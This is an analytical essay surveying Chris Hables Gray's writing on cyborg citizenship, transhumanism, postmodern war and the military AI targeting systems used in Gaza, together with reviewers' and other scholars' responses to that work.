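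The list is useful because it includes the clerk. Many people in a high-technology military never fire a weapon, and a study of only the infantry's bodies would miss them. The link with irregular war is less certain, because civil wars have plenty of local causes and two trends that appear in the same decade need not share a cause. Gray's later account of Al Qaeda in *Homo Ciborg* is more specific. It describes suicide attacks, decentralized command and skilful use of the media as a mirror image of American high-technology war, which would make the "bestial" fighter a cyborg as well.

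### *Cyborg Citizen* and its bill of rights

In *Cyborg Citizen* (2001, though some reviewers date it to 2002), Gray turns from soldiers to everyone else. The book opens with the question "Does participatory evolution require participatory government?" Participatory evolution is Clynes and Kline's idea that people can now deliberately change their own bodies and, in time, their genes. Gray answers yes, because somebody has to choose which changes to make, and if citizens don't, governments and companies will.

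Gray makes the case mostly through examples. The University of California, Los Angeles patented tissue from a patient named John Moore. Doctors can keep a pregnant woman's body working after her death until the baby is born, and Gray warns that a court able to order this could next treat living mothers "as primarily wombs". In 1995 Oregon legislators tried and failed to ban the artificial insemination of unmarried women. Nayar explains in *The politics of the prosthetic* that Gray sees such bills as part of a larger argument about who gets to decide.

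The second chapter proposes ten amendments to the American constitution as a "Cyborg Bill of Rights". Clarke calls it an "ironic but serious proposal". Hollinger (2004), in *Technoculture All the Way Down*, names five of the amendments, and Stoner quotes the first:

- Citizens may travel anywhere, "virtually or in the flesh", at their own risk and expense.
- They have freedom of electronic speech.
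- They have freedom of information.
- They have freedom of consciousness, which covers changing one's own mind by medical, genetic or spiritual means, among others.
- They have a right to death.
- They have freedom of family, sexuality and gender. Congress may not arbitrarily restrict what counts as a family, a marriage or parenthood.

Stoner says that Gray never explains or defends the bill, and asks what travel has to do with cyborgs. He is right about travel, but the family amendment has a clearer purpose because it would block laws like the Oregon bill. The right to death also has an obvious use in Clarke's case of a patient who wants to disconnect from a life-support machine, knowing that death will follow. Gray could have avoided much of the criticism by printing each case next to its amendment.

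The philosopher Neil Levy (2004) raises a deeper problem in *Cyborgs-R-Us*. He argues that human thinking has always depended on the things people make, so we are already cyborgs, and new devices bring only familiar kinds of danger and benefit. If so, the old rights may be enough. Gray has trouble answering this because the two main accounts conflict. *Cyborg Citizen* calls participatory evolution "a fundamentally new development in the history of the human", while *Homo Ciborg* traces cyborgization back to fire and the first tools. Gray's best reply would be to drop the general claim of novelty and point to specific powers that no earlier government had, such as the power to order that a dead woman's body carry a pregnancy.

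A pacemaker wearer faces another new problem because the manufacturer owns the software. "People today have very few rights to the proprietary information implanted in them," Gray told Digital Trends. The freedom of information amendment might help. A later, separate proposal, Boing Boing's *The Cyborg Bill of Rights v1.0* (2017), deals with the body more directly. Its first article would forbid searching, switching off or dismantling part of a person without due process. Neither text has legal force, and Brookings' *Our cyborg future* notes that the law does not recognize cyborgs.

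### What "strong citizenship" asks

Gray's plan calls for more than written rights. He told Danaylov that "We can't be just people who vote", and that the world needs "strong citizenship" of the kind Socrates showed when he risked his life as a soldier for Athens. A soldier is an odd example for someone who wants to end war, but Gray's point is about taking personal risks for the public good.

In *Cyborg Citizen*, Gray thinks that protest can bring fundamental political change only if people put their bodies into it, because the internet is part of the ordinary world and nobody can disrupt that world without physical risk. That would be hard for a person on dialysis, who has as much at stake in medical technology as anyone. *Homo Ciborg* offers gentler models, such as free software, farmers' markets and Burning Man, the festival for which some 50,000 people build a city in the Nevada desert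 each year and then take it down. Burning Man shows that volunteers can run a complicated place for a week, but most political problems last longer and the people involved can't leave them behind.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book's range was a strength. Hollinger found it "astute and very readable", and thought that Gray had deliberately given up depth to cover a lot of ground. Stoner saw a collection of anecdotes with no argument to connect them. Ippy D, reviewing it for *Peace News* in *Chris Hables Gray, 'Cyborg Citizen'* (2003), was relieved to find it easy to read after getting "a bit lost" in *Postmodern War* and the *Handbook*. Nayar admired the survey but noticed that Gray says little about how citizens already influence which technologies spread. That is the most serious gap in a book about citizenship. Nayar also says that Gray covers the rights of patients who refuse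 vaccination without really addressing public health. Infectious disease is a hard case for a bill of individual rights because one person's refusal can make another ill.

### Gray and the transhumanists

Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and many of them would support the amendment on consciousness. But in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), the transhumanist James Hughes lists Gray with the "left-wing academic cyborgologists" and sees little exchange of ideas between them and his own movement.

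They differ partly over power. Gray expects cyborgization to continue whether or not people like it, and worries about who will control it. *Cyborg Citizen* ends with a warning that the technology makes unprecedented uniformity possible, so a future totalitarian state could be worse than those of the twentieth century.

The other difference is over the singularity, the idea that machines will soon become more intelligent than people and change the world beyond prediction. *Homo Ciborg* calls this a fantasy. Gray says believers wait for an improbable, spontaneous artificial intelligence and ignore the merging of people and machines that is already under way. Gray also argues that technology can never fully replace the biological, and again relies on Gödel, whose work doesn't support this argument any more than it supported the one in the InfoWar essay.

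The 2013 article has a better argument, based on chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Gray and colleagues say that technicians and three grandmasters reprogrammed it every night, which made it a human-machine team. In 2005 two amateurs using three computer programs won a tournament open to such teams. The example no longer holds, because chess programs now play far better than any human and a human partner adds little. AI has also come much further than Gray expected in 2011, though companies built it deliberately and it did not arise spontaneously.

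### *Modified*

Gray, Figueroa-Sarriera and Mentor edited a successor to the *Handbook*, *Modified: Living as a Cyborg* (2021). The *Handbook* had relied heavily on documents and theory. *Modified*, according to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, collects personal accounts of living as a cyborg, in essays, interviews and creative pieces by people from more than 25 countries. The contributors include Haraway, the performance artist Stelarc, the wearable computing pioneer Steve Mann, and Michael Chorost, who wrote an earlier memoir about his hearing implant. The well-known transhumanist Natasha Vita-More also contributed, so the two camps had more contact by then than Hughes saw in 2002.

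The editors also try to separate cyborgs from robots, androids, hybrids and several kinds of prefixed "human", which suggests they still felt a need for finer categories. Personal accounts can help with this, because someone with an implant can explain what it is like to depend on a company for repairs and how that differs from owning a phone.

But the best-known contributors are artists, inventors and theorists, many of whom have made the cyborg their subject or career. They are unlikely to react to the word with the horror that Gray predicted in *Homo Ciborg*. The grandmother with the pacemaker might not want to call herself a cyborg at all.

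## Later work on war and AI, from 2005 to the book on Gaza

Gray's second book on war, *Peace, War and Computers*, went on sale on 26 December 2004, though Gray dates it to 2005. By then the United States had toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq and was fighting insurgents in both countries. Gray calls the book a sequel to *Postmodern War* in a later Daily Kos post, *Military AI Sacred Violence and the War in the Middle East*. Four of the book's eight chapters, grouped as "The Situation", cover war itself, and the other four, grouped as "The Responses", cover ways of resisting it.

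By then, every kind of fighter used computers. In Gray's examples, the US Navy relied on Palm Pilots, an early handheld computer, and American saboteurs had used computer viruses against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia. Marxist guerrillas in Colombia reported that the computers they used to track kidnappings would keep working in the year 2000.

Gray draws on chaos theory to argue that nobody can control postmodern war. In chaotic systems such as the weather, a tiny initial difference can grow into a huge one, so long-range forecasts fail even when the rules are known. For war this is only an analogy, since nobody has equations for an insurgency. The argument is also a problem for peace movements, because their organizers can't foresee the results of their actions either.

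The responses are peace movements, art and citizenship. Gray took the idea of citizenship from *Cyborg Citizen*. The chapter title "Art as Politics by Other Means" adapts Carl von Clausewitz's remark that war continues politics by other means. James Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, praised Gray's "netcentric course of action for a viable peace", a phrase that echoes the term "network-centric warfare".

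Netcentric peace had just had a large test. On 15 February 2003, millions of people around the world marched against the coming invasion of Iraq, and organizers used email and websites to bring them out. Networks could gather a crowd quickly, but Congress had authorized the war four months before the march, and the invasion began five weeks after it.

### The argument about Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel bombed and then invaded the Gaza Strip. Gray responded with an article, "Military AI, sacred violence and war in the Middle East", published in the Spanish journal *Teknokultura* in 2024. He expanded it into a 145-page book, *AI, Sacred Violence, and War—The Case of Gaza* (2025). The book is free to read, and 4S announced that Gray's speaking fees would go towards an Arabic translation.

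Gray accuses Israel of war crimes and crimes against humanity as part of a strategy they call "The Torture of Gaza". They say this strategy "includes ethnic cleansing and is approaching genocide". Israel rejects such charges and says it is fighting Hamas within the law. In September 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry went further than Gray and concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel also denies.

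Gray begins with military policy. He traces collective punishment, disproportionate response and assassination to the seizure of land under colonial rule, and says the Israeli army's ethical code has suffered a "fundamental degradation". Two earlier changes in Israeli military thinking support part of this. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher, who had helped write the code, and General Amos Yadlin argued that an army fighting terrorists may put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians in territory it doesn't control. In 2008 General Gadi Eisenkot promised "disproportionate force" against any village that fired on Israel, as in 2006, when Israel flattened the Beirut district of Dahiya. The written code still forbids soldiers to harm noncombatants, so the decline is probably more in doctrine than in the text.

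Gray then discusses the machines. Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, Lavender flags people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a suspect has gone home. Gray includes them in a longer list of American and Israeli systems and says that companies and armies tested them all on Palestinians and then advertised the fact. That claim doesn't fit Maven, a Pentagon program for finding objects in drone video, which American forces first used against Islamic State. Iron Dome, also on the list, is hard to fit into an argument about illusions because it does shoot down rockets.

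Gray traces the goal to religion. Fundamentalists believe that God gave the land to the Jewish people, so no government may bargain it away. Gray thinks this belief has joined with the army's technophilia, and writes in the Daily Kos post that "when one combines technophilia with fundamentalist beliefs horrible things happen."

Ministers from religious settler parties, in government since the end of 2022, have called for Jews to settle Gaza again and for Palestinians to leave. But Kasher, Yadlin and Eisenkot changed military thinking long before those ministers took office, and the army was already using AI to find targets in 2021. Religion therefore explains some ministers' aims for Gaza better than it explains how officers chose what to bomb.

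The evidence for technophilia is better. Israel had guarded Gaza with a fence full of cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October, Hamas knocked out much of this equipment with cheap drones and broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers.

Gray concludes that such technology can't bring victory, because postmodern war rules out military victories and depends on winning people over. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) records that in January 2024 the Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, declared "intense combat" over, at least in northern Gaza. Apart from a two-month truce in early 2025, the war continued until the ceasefire of October 2025, when Hamas still held part of the Strip. Most of the hostages who came home alive were freed through negotiated deals, which fits Gray's old rule that "wars can only be won politically". A defender of the war could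 still claim a limited victory, because Israel had killed most of Hamas's top leaders by the time of the ceasefire.

### What the reviewers asked for

*Teknokultura* published its three anonymous reviews of the article, all friendly, as *Open Peer Review of article Vol.21 N.2*. Reviewer A thought the article needed no significant changes, but suggested that Gray be more specific about how the data Israel collects feeds into the AI's decisions and about when the ethical code changed.

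Reviewer B admired the article's "strong social concern" and its structure, but noted "extended recitations of war discourses and AI practices" and four quotations without references. The reviewer also suggested covering the AI and the war rhetoric of Hamas and others on its side, perhaps in a follow-up article. Reviewer C found typos and an untidy bibliography, and wanted Gray to acknowledge the war's "settler colonial character". Gray made some changes before publication.

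The request about Hamas matters more than Reviewer B implied. Gray's theory is about a whole system of war, and Hamas also makes sacred claims to the land and films its attacks for an audience. If one side's scripture helps explain its violence, readers will want to know whether the other side's does too. Reviewer A's question about data is more urgent, because the answer affects who is to blame for the deaths.

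### How much was the software?

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Decide Who Is a Target* summarizes his reports. Gospel could produce 100 new bombing targets a day by processing more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza.

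Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, works in several steps:

- Engineers give the software data about people whom the army already believes to be militants.
- The software learns which features they share. These might include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often.
- It then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they match.
- Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a target.

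People choose the software's training data and set the score that puts someone on the list. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would teach the software to find more people like them. Officers could lengthen the list whenever they wanted by lowering the passing score.

Abraham reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. In the first weeks of the war, according to two of the sources, the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

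An error rate of 10% would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Even without those errors, officers could have bombed each of the other 33,300 at home and killed up to 20 civilians each time without breaking the rules. By this rough comparison, most of the killing that the system allowed came from the rule about bystanders, which commanders wrote.

The software still mattered, because a permissive rule does less damage when officers have only 50 targets. 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, written when the death toll was approaching 30,000, describes how Gospel arrived alongside looser rules on bombing. It calls the promise of AI-enabled precision "a confabulation".

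The Israeli military describes the systems very differently. It has said that Gospel helps it attack Hamas precisely, with minimal harm to people who are not involved. It has also said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, that analysts examine each target independently, and that no AI decides who is a terrorist. Some of this is compatible with Abraham's reports, because a bomb that hits the chosen house can still kill everyone inside, and analysts can approve every name while hardly looking at any of them. The disagreement is over how carefully people checked the targets, and the military has not published the records that would settle it.

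No one has published a list showing which strikes came from which system, so nobody can say what percentage of the deaths to attribute to the software. Much of the harm had little to do with target lists. Soldiers demolished whole neighbourhoods with explosives and bulldozers, and Israel restricted food, fuel and medicine.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly emphasizes people and institutions. Downey (2025) treats AI as an alibi, because its predictions of possible violence serve to justify actual violence. He also calls it a fallacy to think that a "human in the loop", someone who must approve each decision, makes the system safe. If Abraham's figure of 20 seconds is right, Downey has a good case.

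*Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), Jacobin's review of Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War*, reports that King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military and technology worlds. King found that fears and hopes about fully autonomous weapons distract from a slower change, in which armed forces and Silicon Valley are merging with each other and gradually automating military organizations. His interviews provide evidence that Gray's published sources can't, though insiders have a reason to stress that humans remain in charge.

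IEMed (2025) gives an example of this slower change. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, built a large language model that analysts can ask about particular people. It is thought to have been trained on Palestinians' intercepted conversations in Arabic. Over the previous decade, Israeli intelligence had moved soldiers from listening and translation to data work and had recruited fewer who knew Arabic. That staffing decision created a weakness, because an analyst who can't read the original conversations has no good way to check the model's answers.

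In *ghost in a rhetorical machine*, an essay published by Reboot, Zhanpei Fang argues that even critics of military AI, such as Gray, blame the algorithm for violence that people commit, and exaggerate how new it is. Gray mostly avoids these mistakes, because they blame people's enthusiasm for AI and trace computerized war back to Vietnam. But the book's abstract calls the assault on Gaza "AI-directed", which suggests that the software was in command. Gray's rule from the Vincennes case, to judge a weapon together with the people and policies behind it, fits Gaza better.

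After eleven days of fighting in Gaza in May 2021, an Israeli intelligence officer called AI a "power multiplier", according to a *Jerusalem Post* report that Faulkner relays in *Israel*. Gray had also seen this sales pitch before, in the American slogan that information is a "force multiplier". If the rules of engagement are loose, the software also increases civilian deaths.

### "Algorithmic Intelligence"

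Gray reads the letters "AI" as "Algorithmic Intelligence", a term coined by their colleague Ángel Gordo of the Complutense University of Madrid. In *Virus Is a Language*, Gray (2025) explains that they use the term because what people mean by AI keeps changing with what engineers can build and how well the label sells. Gray distinguishes the thinking machine that Alan Turing and science fiction writers imagined from today's AI, which depends on "masses of simple calculators". Gray describes an algorithm as a recipe that repeatedly produces a specific result.

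The name is useful because an algorithm, like a recipe, is written by someone, so "algorithmic" reminds people to ask who wrote the program and who profits from it. But it suits ordinary programs better than systems that learn, since nobody wrote the rule Lavender uses to identify militants. Gray's phrase for algorithms, "little hunks of semi-intelligence", also gives a poor idea of what the general-purpose models of 2026 can do by combining billions of simple calculations.

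*Virus Is a Language* is about how biological viruses, computer programs and ideas such as the QAnon conspiracy theory behave alike. Gray says that AI learns the way viruses evolve, by making many tries, keeping the ones that come closer to working and trying again. That describes evolutionary programming, but most current AI learns through backpropagation, which works out how much each number inside the model contributed to an error. Training then adjusts all of those numbers at once to reduce the error. Gray mentions backpropagation but conflates the two methods.

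Gray also reports a test that the comparison failed. In 2014, Princeton researchers modelled Facebook as an epidemic and predicted that it would lose 80% of its users by 2017. Instead, it grew from 1.3 billion users to 2 billion. Gray suggests that the model may not be "totally off", since growth stalled for a while in 2021, and says that the symptoms of infection are all around us anyway. If he can keep the analogy after an error that large, it isn't much use for prediction, though it may still help readers picture how rumours spread.

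The book applies Gray's work on InfoWar to American politics. Gray thinks psychological operations failed to win the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but sometimes helped to bring down governments. In Gray's view, the same methods later returned to the United States through social media, whose algorithms favour extreme emotions because these keep people on the site. "QAnon is blowback," they write, using the CIA's term for an operation that rebounds on the country that ran it. Gray has also written an article on elections and political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of politicians.

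Gray has little faith in the usual remedies. The research institute Data & Society proposed that companies publish impact statements for their algorithms, and Gray answers that anyone with enough money can buy the statement they want. Gray also dismisses the Biden administration's "AI Bill of Rights" as vague and unenforceable, and adds that people need protection from AI, not a bill of rights for it. Gray seems to have misread the title, because the document listed protections for people, including one against discrimination by algorithms. The complaint about enforcement is fair, since the document was only advice, but it is surprising because Gray's own Cyborg Bill of Rights was also unenforceable.

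Goldsmiths Press published *Virus Is a Language* on 21 October 2025. Gray announced another book, *Infoisms*, in 2013, but it does not seem to have appeared. The author note in Gray's Gaza book doesn't mention *Infoisms*, though it lists *Virus Is a Language*, which was still months from publication.
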